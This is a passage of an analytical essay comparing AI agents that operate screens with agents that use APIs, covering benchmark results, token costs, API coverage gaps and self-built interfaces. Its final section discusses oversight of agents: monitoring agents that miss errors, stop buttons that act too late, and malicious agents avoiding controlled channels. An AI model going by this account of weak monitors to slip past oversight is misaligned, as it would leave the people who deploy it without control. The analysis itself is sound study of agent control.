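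The improvement doesn't measure the effect of tools alone, because the full system also adds the checker and better ways of keeping track of a long job. The checker approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, mostly because it missed wrong values in files that were otherwise in order.

The researchers also report that the same model, Opus 4.8, gained points on four other benchmarks: 9 on Windows tasks, 13 and 19 on two sets of phone tasks, and one on OSWorld-Verified, where it already scored 80.9 with screenshots. So the success premise holds up fairly well for a strong model doing short jobs on a familiar desktop.

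### Tasks that real users choose

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let users write their own tasks, instead of having benchmark designers decide in advance which tasks suit tools. Two anonymous agents attempted each task on identical computers. The user then watched recordings of both, picked the better agent and judged whether each had done the task correctly. After filtering, 2,201 votes on 12 agents remained.

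One of the agents, CoAct-1, runs on o3 and combines screen control with code. Its reported score of 60.1 percent on OSWorld-Verified was a leading result at the time. In the Arena, users judged it correct 41.8 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which worked through the screen. CoAct-1 was competitive on technical work such as debugging, but on general tasks it often wrote code when a few clicks would have been better. Its successful runs averaged only about three steps, so its tools worked quickly when they suited the task.

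Some features of the Arena favoured screen agents. The researchers removed tasks that agents couldn't do through a GUI, which excluded jobs where tools might have been essential. Users judged from screen recordings, which didn't show errors in tool calls and may also have hidden some successful work. CoAct-1 received 110 votes, so its correct rate is uncertain by about nine points in either direction.

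The Arena also did not include o3 with the screen alone, so its results don't measure how much CoAct-1 gained from its tools. The closest entry is o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, which users judged correct 15.4 percent of the time. CoAct-1 may therefore have gained a great deal from code and still finished behind models that were better at using a screen.

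## Differences in cost and speed

The third premise is that any remaining difference in price and speed does not matter. That difference varies widely between studies. On WebArena, GPT-4o's browsing cost about a twelfth as much as its API calls. In the engineering benchmark, however, using the screen cost three to four times as much as using the command line, and in the web shops, using web pages cost up to five times as much as using programs. Reflex's ratio of 45 is far higher than these.

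### Where the tokens and the time go

A model keeps nothing between calls, so the surrounding program has to send the instructions, the tool descriptions and the history again at every turn. On average:

```
input tokens = turns × (instructions and tool descriptions
                        + screenshots kept × tokens per screenshot
                        + text of earlier turns)
```

Suppose a job takes 50 turns and each screenshot uses 1,500 tokens. Sending only the latest screenshot at each turn adds 75,000 tokens in total, while sending the last four adds about 291,000. Sending all of them adds 1.9 million, because the prompt gets longer at every turn. Developers therefore drop old screenshots, at the risk that the agent loses information from earlier screens.

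An agent that calls tools instead uses tokens for the tools' descriptions, which are sent with every call. If the descriptions take up 20,000 tokens, eight calls use 160,000, more than twice as many as the images use for the screen agent that keeps only its latest screenshot. This is why browsing was cheaper than API calls on WebArena. Providers usually charge less for parts of the prompt cached from an earlier call, which lowers the cost of both histories and descriptions.

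Some screen agents also call a model several times for each step. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang) describes designs that use separate calls to plan the step, find the target on the screen, and reflect on or judge the result. These agents took minutes per task.

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured where the time goes in newer agents. It tested 56 screen-only agents, each a different combination of model, surrounding program and reasoning setting, on 50 OSWorld tasks using identical virtual machines. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, averaged 90 seconds a task. The model and its program took 76 of those seconds, and performing the actions and returning screenshots took the other 14.

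Much of those 14 seconds is deliberate waiting, because standard test software pauses for two seconds after each action so that the application can respond. When the researchers built a faster connection without this pause, processing time fell to a third of a second per task, but the average task took longer, at 99 seconds. Screenshots now arrived before the application had changed. In one case the agent opened a Save As window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and needed another 5.8 seconds to request a second one. An API call usually avoids this problem because the server replies once it has a result.

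### The Reflex test

Reflex tested two agents on an admin panel with 900 customers, 600 orders and 324 reviews. One operated the panel in a browser through screenshots and clicks, and the other called the functions behind the same buttons. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. They had to find the customer named Smith with the most orders, accept all his pending reviews, and mark his latest open order as delivered.

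With this short description of the task, the screen agent accepted one of the four pending reviews and moved on. The other three were further down the page. Reflex then wrote a 14-step walkthrough naming the menus, tabs and fields to use, and with it the screen agent succeeded in all three of its runs. The API agent succeeded in all five of its runs without a walkthrough.

| Average per run | Screen | API | Ratio |
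|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Input tokens | 550,976 | 12,151 | 45 |
| Output tokens | 37,962 | 934 | 41 |
| Time | 1,003 seconds | 19.7 seconds | 51 |
| Cost at $2 and $10 per million input and output tokens | $1.48 | $0.034 | 44 |

(The prices are an illustration, not what Anthropic charged.)

The ratio of 45 is the product of two factors of about equal size. The screen agent called the model 6.6 times as often, and each call carried 6.8 times as much new input. Reflex's *Browser agent vs API agent benchmark*, the documentation published with the code, reports that the screen agent read another 529,000 tokens from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, a screen run costs $1.59 and the ratio is 47.

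Reflex has a commercial interest in reporting a large number. It sells a web framework, and its *500,000 Tokens to Click a Dropdown* uses the same test to promote a feature that generates API functions from an application's buttons. To its credit, the company published its code and a list of caveats, including a warning against drawing general conclusions from one task.

Three runs are also very few. The screen agent used between 407,000 and 751,000 input tokens, so a single run could have produced a ratio anywhere from 33 to 62. Reflex's first post misreports the range of times as 749 to 1,257 seconds, which is the average plus or minus one standard deviation. The documentation gives the real range, 853 to 1,296 seconds.

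The comparison was also uneven because the agents had different kinds of help. The walkthrough spared the screen agent much of the work of finding its way around. A person had also written about thirty lines of code that turned the raw functions into convenient tools for the API agent. One of these tools loads an order, changes its status and saves it. Because of this bundling, the eight calls made about 14 requests to the application, which accounts for some of the API agent's advantage in turns.

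Reflex says the three missed reviews were "not a model problem", because nothing on the visible page showed that there were more, while the API returned the number of pages of results. That seems too strong, since a person looking for someone's reviews would try scrolling down, and a better agent might too. Sonnet 4 completed fewer than half of OSWorld's tasks by operating the screen. GPT-6 Astra fully completed 87 percent of the 50 tasks in *cua-speedrun*, and Reflex did not repeat its test with a model that capable.

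Reflex also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Through the API, it succeeded in all five attempts and took under eight seconds. Using the screen, it produced no result in either of two attempts because it could not reliably write its answers in the format the browser software required. An API may therefore also save money by making a cheaper model good enough, though two failures caused by one piece of software are weak evidence.

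### Cost per completed task

A cheap attempt that usually fails can be a bad bargain. The fairer measure is:

```
cost per completed task = cost per attempt / success rate
```

In the web shops, for instance, the agent that used ordinary pages cost about five times as much as the search-index agent. It also failed more often, so dividing each agent's cost by its success rate raises the ratio to about six.

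Both observed success rates in the Reflex test were 100 percent, so the formula leaves the costs unchanged. But an agent that succeeds only 37 percent of the time would still complete three out of three runs in one series out of twenty. At a 37 percent success rate, each task completed through the screen would cost $4. Reflex describes only one outcome without the walkthrough, a failure, so a price per completed task can't be calculated for that case.

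The formula gives a correct average over many tasks, but it can mislead anyone who reads it as the price of retrying a task until the agent succeeds. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of their 50 tasks. It fully completed 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times, and six tasks never. At 53 cents an attempt, the average completed task cost 61 cents, but paying for retries did not complete the last six. Allowing five attempts instead of one raised the share of completed tasks only from 87.2 to 88 percent. A user also has to notice a failure before trying again. If an agent accepts one review out of four and carries on, somebody else has to find the other three, and the formula does not include that expense.

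Prices differ almost as much among agents that use the same interface. On a benchmark of 180 tasks on live websites, Browser Use, the company whose software drove Reflex's screen agent, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 81.3 points out of 100 at $1.92 a task, while its own agent scored 72.9 at 11 cents. If the points are treated as success rates, a completed task cost roughly $2.36 with GPT-6.1 Sol and 15 cents with Browser Use's agent, but the points include partial credit, so these figures are approximate. Browser Use also sells the cheaper agent, so it has an interest in the comparison. In *cua-speedrun*, which is not tied to such a product, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra at its highest tested setting both reached the top score of 91.6 and took two minutes a task, but Gemini cost 11 cents a task and Astra cost 71 cents.

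A developer who finds screen use too expensive can therefore often save more by switching to a cheaper model than by building an API, at least on short tasks. The cheaper model would usually reduce the cost of using an API too, so the ratio of screen to API costs with that model remains uncertain.

### When cost and speed amount to capability

The next table takes the averages from the Reflex test and assumes that every run succeeds.

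| | Screen | API |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints handled for $100 | 67 | 2,972 |
| Complaints one agent handles in 24 hours | 86 | 4,385 |
| Agents needed for 4,000 complaints a day | 47 | 1 |
| Cost of 4,000 complaints | $5,926 | $135 |

As with the parking permits, the difference hardly matters to a shop with one complaint a day. For a company with 4,000, it comes to about $5,800 a day. If handling each complaint is worth a dollar to the company, it will automate the work through an API but not through an agent that operates a screen. Other jobs whose value falls between the two prices are probably checks that nobody makes today, such as comparing every invoice with its delivery note. None of the studies so far measures how many such jobs there are, so the evidence shows that the cost premise can fail, but not how often.

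Like the town with its permits, the company could meet a deadline by running more agents at the same total cost. Each of the 47 screen agents would need its own desktop session. Together they would send about 1.5 million new input tokens a minute, and providers limit how much each customer may send. Some accounts are limited to 10,000 input tokens a minute, according to Reflex's documentation. On such an account, a single screen run would take at least 55 minutes, and an API run would take a little over one minute.

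More agents do not help when one agent has to act quickly. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), on a hybrid agent from Alibaba, describes a browser game in which a running dinosaur jumps over obstacles. The task was to score at least 100 without using the browser's developer tools. The obstacles kept moving while the model processed each screenshot, so choosing every jump separately was too slow. The agent instead wrote a small program that monitored the screen and pressed the jump key. When the game switched to night colours, the program stopped detecting obstacles, and the agent rewrote it to compare shapes with the background. The final version made 50 jumps in 60 seconds and scored 156.

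GPT-6 Astra needed about 15 seconds per turn in *cua-speedrun*, so it would have had about four turns in that minute. In this task, an agent's speed limits what it can do, and a lower price per token would not change that. The game offered no API, however, and the agent instead needed permission to run ordinary code as well as operate the screen.

### Whether the interface fixes the number of steps

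Reflex expects the gap it found to last. It argues that better models will make each step cheaper but will not reduce the number of steps, because "the step count is set by the interface". If this were right, the screen agent would always need more turns.

The company's own runs count against the claim. In those runs, the same model took from 43 to 68 turns to follow the same walkthrough on the same panel. In *cua-speedrun*, the average number of mouse and keyboard actions on the same 50 tasks ranged from 19 to 201, depending on the model and its settings.

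Better reasoning can also reduce the time and cost of a task. At the low reasoning setting, an agent using Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older Google model, made 56 model calls per task and scored 33.6. It repeated actions that had failed, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations. At the medium setting, it wrote more than twice as many tokens but made only 33 calls and scored 57.6. The average task took 268 seconds instead of 492 and cost $0.59 instead of $1.40.

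Newer agents also save turns by sending actions in batches. GPT-6 Astra at its low setting performed 19.1 actions per task in 5.9 batches. To isolate the effect of batching, Aggarwal and colleagues limited Astra, at its highest tested setting, to one action per turn. Its score stayed at 91.6, but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds, which means batching had saved nearly a third of the time.

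An agent's plan can affect its speed considerably, even when it uses the same program, mouse and keyboard. In one spreadsheet task, Astra had to clean up a column of film titles. It succeeded in all five runs, using 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches. In the longest run, which took 97 seconds, it entered formulas for successive rows separately and went back to a paste window. In the shortest, which took 40 seconds, it selected all 28 cells, filled them with one formula and saved the file.

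Alibaba's agent can send several actions in one turn. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* says that about 40 percent are batched, with 3.1 actions in the average batch, but it describes the 40 percent in one place as a share of actions and in another as a share of turns. If it is a share of actions, batching saves 27 percent of the turns that the same actions would take one at a time. If it is a share of turns, the saving is 46 percent. On OSWorld 2.0 the agent averaged 136 steps per task, compared with 174 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, which sends single actions. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of batching on a screen-only agent, because the two are different models and more than half of the agent's actions there were shell commands.

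A weaker version of Reflex's claim is true, which is that the interface sets a minimum number of times an agent must look at the screen. An agent can batch actions only as long as it can predict what the screen will show. Alibaba's agent once filled in an email with a sequence of 21 actions, but it stopped when the window for choosing an attachment opened, because it had to see which files were there. The agents that Reflex and others tested often looked at the screen far more times than the minimum.

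If batching cut the 53 turns in the Reflex test to a third, and each turn still carried as many tokens, the screen agent's input tokens would fall from 45 times the API agent's to about 15 times, though this is a guess about one task. An API agent could also use fewer tokens by putting its eight calls into a single script. *cua-speedrun* shows how quickly screen agents are improving, but it has no API agents, so it can't show whether screen agents are catching up with them.

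### What cheaper tokens would change

Lower token prices would reduce the cost of both routes but barely change the ratio between them. If input and output prices both fell by 90 percent, a run in the Reflex test would cost 15 cents through the screen and a third of a cent through the API, and the ratio would still be 44. Cutting one price more than the other would also matter little, because the screen agent used 45 times as much new input and 41 times as much output. Leaving aside cached tokens, the ratio of costs must therefore lie between 41 and 45. It can move outside that range only if the number of tokens a route needs changes, through fewer turns, smaller screenshots or shorter tool descriptions.

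After such a price cut, a company with a fixed list of jobs would save less money by using an API. The company with 4,000 complaints would save about $580 a day instead of $5,800, and more of the jobs on its list would be worth doing at the screen. But the ratio between the two costs would stay the same, so for somebody with a fixed budget, a hundred dollars would still buy 44 times as many completed complaints through the API as at the screen.

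People may also spend the savings on longer jobs. At its high setting, GPT-6 Astra cost 64 cents and took 101 seconds per task on OSWorld, but it cost $7.39 and took 15 minutes per task on the long workflows of OSWorld 2.0. It scored 75.0 on those workflows, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, the cheapest agent with a recorded cost, scored 34.0 at 39 cents per task. Agents do not yet combine low cost with high success on long tasks, as they do on short ones.

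The cost of building an API does not fall with the price of tokens. Reflex says that companies with twenty or more internal tools usually choose screen agents because writing an interface for each tool is too expensive. If an API takes $500 of working time to build and saves $1.45 per run at the illustrative prices, it pays for itself after about 350 runs. If tokens become ten times cheaper, that rises to about 3,500 runs. Cheaper tokens therefore favour operating the screen for software that agents use only occasionally, unless APIs also become cheaper to build.

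## Gaps in APIs, and agents that write their own

Whether a company has to build an API depends on how much of its software already has one. Agents still need the screen because APIs have gaps, but the premise that agents can do everything through the screen fails only if useful functions are missing from it.

### Functions that only the screen offers

*Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (Peng, 2026) looked for gaps in the APIs of 30 products, including GitHub, Slack, Figma and the video editor CapCut. A language model listed each product's features from its public documentation, and a reviewer corrected the lists. A feature had to be something a user would want for its own sake, such as exporting a video, rather than a step like clicking the export button. The corrected lists contained 1,299 features.

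Peng then checked whether a program could use each feature through an official, stable interface. Automated clicking didn't count, and neither did third-party wrappers unless the vendor endorsed them. Programs could fully use 71.5 percent of the features. For another 16.5 percent, the interface covered only part of the feature, for example by letting a program read data but not change it. The remaining 12.0 percent had no such interface.

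Most of the APIs let a program create, read, change and delete records, but many leave out analysis and settings. Notion's API mostly handles databases and doesn't cover comments or permission management. CapCut offers almost no API access. Coverage is best in tools for software developers and businesses.

The measure that gives the paper its name is stricter. Each feature gets up to three points for access, three for documentation and three for safety controls:

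```
coverage score = average over all features of
                 (access + documentation + control) / 9
```

The 71.5 percent figure is a better measure of the share of features an agent can use than the median product score of 0.55, which doesn't measure that share. It still depends on one expert's judgment, although Peng published the evidence for every score. It also gives a feature people use every hour the same weight as one they use once a year.

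The list also starts from what people can do with each product, so it leaves out any function that only the API offers. Peng assumes that agents can operate any visible feature and did not run a screen agent to check. The study therefore can't show which functions are missing from the screen interface, though it does show which are missing from APIs.

Agents can sometimes achieve a result even when the API lacks the function for it. Peng gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 only the APIs of ten self-hosted systems. It completed 56 of the 58 tasks that the APIs had functions for, and none of the 19 that needed a missing function. In another task, the agent had to restore an earlier version of a page in BookStack, a documentation tool whose API has no restore function. It used the editing function to put the old text back. Peng excluded this task from the results because it no longer tested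 a missing function, but it suggests that the 12 percent somewhat overstates what agents can't achieve through APIs.

### Functions that are hard to reach by screen

Screen agents often have trouble setting exact values. A command can set a shape's position in a diagram directly, while a screen agent often has to drag the shape into place. *GUI vs. CLI* gives this as a reason why commands did well on visual design. The task is still possible on a screen, though, and many drawing programs also have a box for typing a shape's exact position.

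*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested three coding agents on phone tasks without giving them any information from the screen. On two existing sets of tasks, they were competitive with leading screen agents and needed far fewer steps. Their advantage was larger on 45 new types of task, but the researchers designed these to cover requests that suit the screen poorly, so the result doesn't show how often people make such requests.

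*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 114 long tasks based on real requests. In one, an agent notices a spike of errors on a website's dashboard, edits the server's configuration file and checks the dashboard again. The best agent with both a screen and a command line completed 41.2 percent of the tasks. No model completed more than 1.8 percent with the screen alone, or more than 3.5 percent with the command line alone.

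This result does not refute the reach premise. It shows that current agents need the command line for such jobs, but not that the screen lacks the necessary functions. Li and colleagues chose tasks that they judged to require both routes, so agents with only one were likely to score low. They explain that the screen-only agents failed because screenshots filled the model's context window, the amount of input it can take in at once, before the task ended. Other screen agents avoid this by dropping old screenshots. A person could also edit a configuration file on screen, using a text editor.

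### AXIS: practising on Word and keeping what works

There is also a third possibility besides using the screen and waiting for somebody to supply an API, which is that an agent builds the programmatic access itself. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AXIS*, describe an early system of this kind for Microsoft Word. It works in three stages:

1. **Practice.** An agent follows instructions from Word's help documents or tries out the menus on its own. The system records what it does.
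2. **Writing.** A second agent picks out useful stretches of the record. A third turns each stretch into a function, replacing details such as the text to insert with parameters. A fourth reads Word's API documentation and replaces clicks with API calls.
3. **Testing.** The system checks the form of the code and runs it in Word with different inputs. Another agent checks the resulting document.

Inserting a two-by-two table takes a sequence of clicks through the Insert menu, which AXIS can turn into one function. Starting with six basic actions and 347 practice files, AXIS produced 73 functions, 29 of which call other functions.

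On 50 Word tasks, the AXIS agent with these functions succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a screen agent called UFO. Both used GPT-4o. The AXIS agent took half as long, at 30 seconds a task, and cost half as much, at 20 cents. It still used the screen often, with 48 screen actions and 39 API calls over the whole test.

The 50 tasks came from wikiHow and Microsoft's support website, and AXIS had practised on Word's help documents, so AXIS's functions may have suited the test unusually well. Microsoft had also already given Word an extensive API. AXIS found and packaged useful combinations of the API's functions, but it did not create access where none existed. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the system supports few applications that lack a Python interface.

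### CLI-Anything: commands on top of the real program

CLI-Anything, by Yang and colleagues, gives a coding agent a written procedure for turning an application into a set of commands, using the software's internals instead of recorded clicks. The agent first looks for the engine that does the application's work, the format in which it stores projects, and any existing scripting tools. It then designs commands around the things a user works with, such as tracks, pages or layers, and connects them to the real program. It tests the exported files and writes instructions so that other agents can use the commands.

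One example is the tool for Blender, a 3D modelling program, which has 53 public commands. A command such as "add a cube" changes a text description of the scene. The tool checks the description and translates it into a script for Blender's own Python interface. Blender runs the script without opening a window and does all the rendering. The tool then checks that Blender produced an image, because a program can report success and leave no output.

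The card game Slay the Spire II has no such scripting interface, so its CLI-Anything tool includes a small program that runs inside the game. The program reads the player's cards and the enemies' intentions, and offers 24 actions, such as playing a card or choosing a path on the map. It performs some of these actions by triggering the game's own buttons. Programmatic access therefore doesn't always have to come from the original developer, but this tool works only because outsiders can load their own code into the game.

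Yang and colleagues evaluate the project by its size and use. Its catalogue lists 83 command-line tools, 18 of them by third parties, and agents make 87.8 percent of the recorded calls to the catalogue's service. These figures show interest from agents or the people who run them, but not how often agents complete their tasks with the tools.

### ANIS: testing every command before keeping it

*A Decade in a Day* studies what makes an interface easy for an agent by comparing old and new versions of the same software. In one task, an agent had to colour a map of countries by GDP in equal steps, using the mapping program QGIS. In version 3.10, it had to build eleven ranges one by one, and it failed after 33 turns. Version 3.44 has an operation that creates all the ranges from a single step size, and the same agent succeeded in 11 turns. Across two models and six applications, agents did better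 with the newest version than the oldest in all 12 comparisons. Developers had been improving these applications for people, and the changes helped agents too.

The researchers then built ANIS, the Agent-Native Interface Synthesizer, which tries to produce such improvements automatically:

1. It collects possible operations from the running application, including its menus and the functions it offers to programmers.
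2. A coding agent writes a command for each operation and runs it. ANIS saves and reopens the file, and keeps the command only if its effect is still there.
3. ANIS groups the commands by what they act on, such as map layers. Where it can, it pairs each command that changes a value with one that reads it back.
4. When agents repeat the same sequence of commands in at least three requests, ANIS checks whether the requests share a goal. If they do, it packages the sequence as one "goal-level" command and tests it on a clean file.

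One goal-level command, for example, creates a printable map and adds the legend, scale bar and title, which otherwise takes five commands.

The main test has 368 tasks in eight applications. Two inexpensive models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted every task three times, and a task counts as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded.

| Interface | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tokens per task (DeepSeek) |
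|---|---|---|---|
| The software's own developer kit | 68.5% | 61.4% | 84,400 |
| Commands generated by CLI-Anything | 17.4% | 15.8% | 67,000 |
| Commands generated by ANIS | 72.3% | 64.9% | 22,600 |
| ANIS with goal-level commands | 74.5% | 67.4% | 21,200 |

(A developer kit is the set of functions and documentation that a software company offers to programmers.)

The token saving of about 73 percent is much clearer than the gain in success. DeepSeek solved about 14 more of the 368 tasks with ANIS's basic commands than with the developer kit. Adding goal-level commands raised the total by another eight, but ANIS had learned those commands from the same tasks. When it learned them from some tasks and was tested on 110 others, the number solved rose from 64 to 67. The token counts leave out the work of building the interfaces, which took 17 to 36 hours per application.

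Allowing three attempts raises all the success rates. An agent that solves 74.5 percent of tasks within three attempts might solve anywhere from about 25 to 74.5 percent in a single attempt, depending on how consistently it solves the same tasks. Someone using the agent for real work would also need to work out which attempt had succeeded.

No agent in the test worked through the screen, so the study shows that generated commands can improve on a developer kit, but not that they beat clicking. The researchers also removed tasks whose results aren't saved in a file, such as changing the zoom, and these tasks often suit agents that use the screen.

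CLI-Anything scored 17.4 percent in the ANIS test, while its commands achieved 48.2 percent in *GUI vs. CLI*, which used a stronger model and chose applications that already had commands. In the ANIS test, the researchers generated the commands themselves, and missing commands accounted for 98.7 percent of the failures. The low score mostly reflects gaps in those generated commands, a problem that *GUI vs. CLI* had also found.

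ANIS also has gaps. In FreeCAD, DeepSeek solved 30 of 31 tasks with the developer kit but only 24 with ANIS. The researchers mainly blame missing commands, since FreeCAD's operations often depend on other objects that are hard to set up automatically. By their count, though, a missing command explains only two of the seven ANIS failures, and in the other five, the agent had the commands it needed.

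DeepSeek's success rate fell from 72.3 to 60.3 percent when the researchers told it not to use the commands that read values back. In one of these runs, the agent had to turn a chair to face a table. It rotated the chair by 180 degrees and received a message that the command had worked, but the chair ended up facing sideways. The agent could have avoided this by reading the chair's original position.

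Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, scored 77.4 percent on the same tasks with only the developer kits, which is higher than either of the cheaper models scored with ANIS. A coding agent running on Opus 4.8, another strong model, had written the ANIS commands, so ANIS partly passes a strong model's work on to weaker ones. The researchers did not test whether Opus 4.6 would also benefit from the commands.

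### Coding agents on tasks meant for the screen

An agent that can write code doesn't always need to build a lasting interface, because it can write a short script for the job and then discard it. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) tested how well this works on OSWorld-Verified in May 2026. It placed the coding agents Codex and Claude Code inside each test computer and gave them the ordinary task descriptions, with no special training or instructions for using the screen.

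| Model | At the screen | Coding agent | Coding agent after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% | 68.5% |

Even the unaudited scores are high for tasks that researchers designed to test screen use. The audited scores are less reliable as a comparison because the screen agents have no audited scores. If the audit corrected verifiers that had rejected good work, auditing the screen agents' results might have raised their scores too. Li and colleagues found an even closer match in a separate test on OSWorld, where a command-line agent that saw no images was about as accurate as a screen agent using the same model and took half the steps.

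A high OSWorld score can therefore come partly from code. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, marks which entries used code. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0 percent without code or an accessibility tree, so its score measures screen use. But coding agents can do many of the same tasks, so even that score is weak evidence about jobs that can only be done through the screen.

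*GUI vs. CLI* forbade agents to write code, which also helps explain the screen's large lead in that study. Its tasks were adapted from an earlier benchmark, *OpenComputer* (2026), which let Claude Sonnet 4.6 combine CLI-Anything's commands with its own scripts. This agent passed 67.2 percent of 343 tasks in an average of 141 seconds, while the same model using the screen passed 73.0 percent in an average of 622 seconds. The screen's lead was about 6 points when the other agent could write code, compared with 24 points for the same model in *GUI vs. CLI*. The tasks weren't identical, so the ban on code may not explain the whole difference. *OpenComputer* also favored the screen, because many of its original instructions described steps on the screen.

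### Useful access and supplied infrastructure

Programmatic access can be very useful to an agent even if nobody has to supply it. In a hypothetical case, an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks using only the screen, 72 if it can also write and run code, and 75 if it is also given a finished set of commands. Programmatic access adds 15 tasks, 12 from code the agent writes itself and only three from the supplied commands.

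If researchers gave tools to a screen-only agent, they would credit the tools with all 15. To find out whether agents need supplied infrastructure, they should measure what it adds to an agent that already has a screen and can write code. The early test by Yan and colleagues came close to this, and MCP tools added only 4.5 points.

Agents that write their own interfaces still depend on other people's work. AXIS needed Microsoft's API for Word, and ANIS needed functions that each application already offered. The coding agents on OSWorld used ordinary programming tools and file formats. The results therefore count against the need for infrastructure only if "infrastructure" excludes ordinary APIs and other tools built for human programmers.

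Supplied interfaces can also be worth having when an agent could write its own. If a thousand companies use the same program, it makes little sense for each company's agent to spend a day or more building the same commands. One agent can build them and share them through a catalogue like CLI-Anything's, which makes them supplied infrastructure for everybody else. Weaker models may gain the most, since Haiku would probably struggle to write the commands that Opus 4.8 wrote for it.

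An agent has far fewer ways to build its own access to software that runs on somebody else's computers. It can inspect a program on its own machine, edit the program's files and sometimes load code into it. With a web service, it can use only the pages and functions that the service makes available. If a function is available only through a button on a page, the agent can write a script that clicks the button. This may save time on repeated jobs, but it doesn't let the agent do anything it couldn't already do by clicking the button itself.

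An agent also cannot grant itself permission on another party's behalf. It could write a command that enters an appointment in a dental practice's booking system, but the practice would still decide whether to accept bookings from agents.

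## What infrastructure adds to permission and control

Like the dental practice, a shop can let agents use its ordinary pages, offer them a separate interface, or turn them away. According to the control premise, infrastructure makes an agent's actions easier to attribute, limit and stop. Whether this is true depends partly on who wants the control, because the customer who sends an agent and the shop that receives it have different needs.

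### One purchase made two ways

Suppose Ana asks an agent to buy a kettle for at most $80, and it mistakenly orders a box of twelve for $600. The agent could place this order by clicking through the shop's website in Ana's account, or by calling a purchasing interface that the shop built for agents. In the comparison below, the interface is a good one of the kind Chan and colleagues propose, with an agent ID, a spending permission that Ana set, and a channel that the shop can close. A real interface might have only some of these features, or none.

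| | At the screen, in Ana's account | Through the agent interface |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the shop records as acting | Ana | Ana, her agent and the company that runs it |
| What enforces the $80 limit | The agent's own care, a confirmation from Ana, or a limit on her card | The shop's server, which rejects larger orders |
| Who can stop the agent | Ana and the company that runs the agent. The shop can block Ana's account, or the agent if it recognizes it | Ana and the company. The shop can also shut out this agent and leave Ana's own access alone |
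| What people can undo | They can cancel before dispatch and return the kettles afterwards | The same, unless the shop holds agents' orders for a while before sending them |

If Ana's agent orders through the screen, the shop's records show that Ana ordered twelve kettles. When she complains, the shop has only her word that an agent did it, and it can't check whether the same agent made the same mistake for other customers. With agent IDs, it could search its orders and find another forty boxes ordered by that agent. An ordinary API key would often help less, because it may identify only an account or a program.

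But an agent that works through the screen isn't anonymous. Chan and colleagues point out that a service that requires a login attributes an agent's actions to its user by default, and a bank has usually checked who that user is. Other services know only a pseudonym. The shop already knew the account was Ana's, so it mainly learns from the interface who was acting within it.

The interface helps most with enforcing the spending limit. The request includes the product, quantity and price, so the shop can compare them with Ana's permission before it accepts the order. The interface makes little difference to undoing the order, because the kettles still have to be shipped back.

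Programmatic access can also make an agent harder to interrupt in time. At the speeds in the parking example, if a supervisor notices a wrong setting after ten minutes, the screen agent will have entered two permits and the API agent 300, even though both have the same stop button. The town could make the agent pause for inspection after the first 20 permits, but someone would have to plan that in advance. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. Their warning increasingly applies to screen agents too, since some now send many clicks in one batch.

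### Controls that work at the screen

Ana can control a good deal without the shop's help. She can give the agent a separate account with no saved card or, at work, an account whose orders a manager must approve. Her browser can ask her to confirm before it submits a payment. She can record the screen to see afterwards what the agent did, and she can run the agent in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, to keep it away from her other files.

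Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched on September 8, 2026, combines several of these controls. According to Meta's account in Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Muse runs in a virtual machine, asks users to confirm sensitive actions, and needs a second agent called Sentinel to approve anything it sends online. Muse pays with a single-use card from Link by Stripe, a payment service, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. This prevents repeat charges. If the issuer also caps the amount at $80, the order for twelve kettles fails at checkout, and the shop doesn't have to change anything.

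Confirmations are harder to get right at the screen than through an API. With an API, the program around the agent can hold every call to the purchase function until Ana approves it. At the screen, the program must recognize which click commits her to something, but a "Continue" button may open another page on one site and place the order on the next. If the program asked about every click, Ana would soon approve them all without reading. Confirmations also need to include the details of the order, because she will probably approve a box of twelve kettles by mistake if the window shows only "Buy this kettle?"

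A recording can show the page the agent was looking at, which a log of API calls leaves out. For example, the listing might have put the pack size in tiny print. But somebody has to watch the recording, which is impractical for a company with a thousand agents, while a program can search a log in seconds. People need both for a hybrid agent, because recordings in Computer Agent Arena didn't show errors in tool calls.

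A second agent that monitors the first may miss problems. The checker in *StateAct*, for example, approved most of the imperfect results it saw. A monitor that only has to spot dangerous actions might do better, but anyone relying on one should first ask for its measured detection rate.

Many of these controls count as agent infrastructure under Chan and colleagues' definition because they sit outside the agent and let people intervene. None of them gives the agent a new way to operate software, so a company can have strong or weak controls with or without an API.

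But they do little for the shop, which can't see Ana's confirmation or her recording and has no say in what Sentinel approves. To know which customers are agents, or to stop one that is misbehaving, the shop needs either the cooperation of the company that runs the agent or infrastructure of its own.

### Agents that stay outside

The most serious problem for the control premise is that rules on a special channel bind only the agents that use it. Someone running a scam, or a company that dislikes the conditions, can send an agent to the pages that people use instead. Chan and colleagues accept that a lack of oversight or recourse may discourage beneficial uses of agents without much hindering motivated malicious actors. The agents that people most need to trace and stop are therefore the least likely to use the channel, and every improvement in screen use makes it easier for them to avoid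 it.

Chan and colleagues note that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognize them, while oversight layers and rollbacks help even if few people adopt them. For example, Ana's confirmation window protects her even if nobody else has one, but her agent's ID won't help her until shops recognize it.

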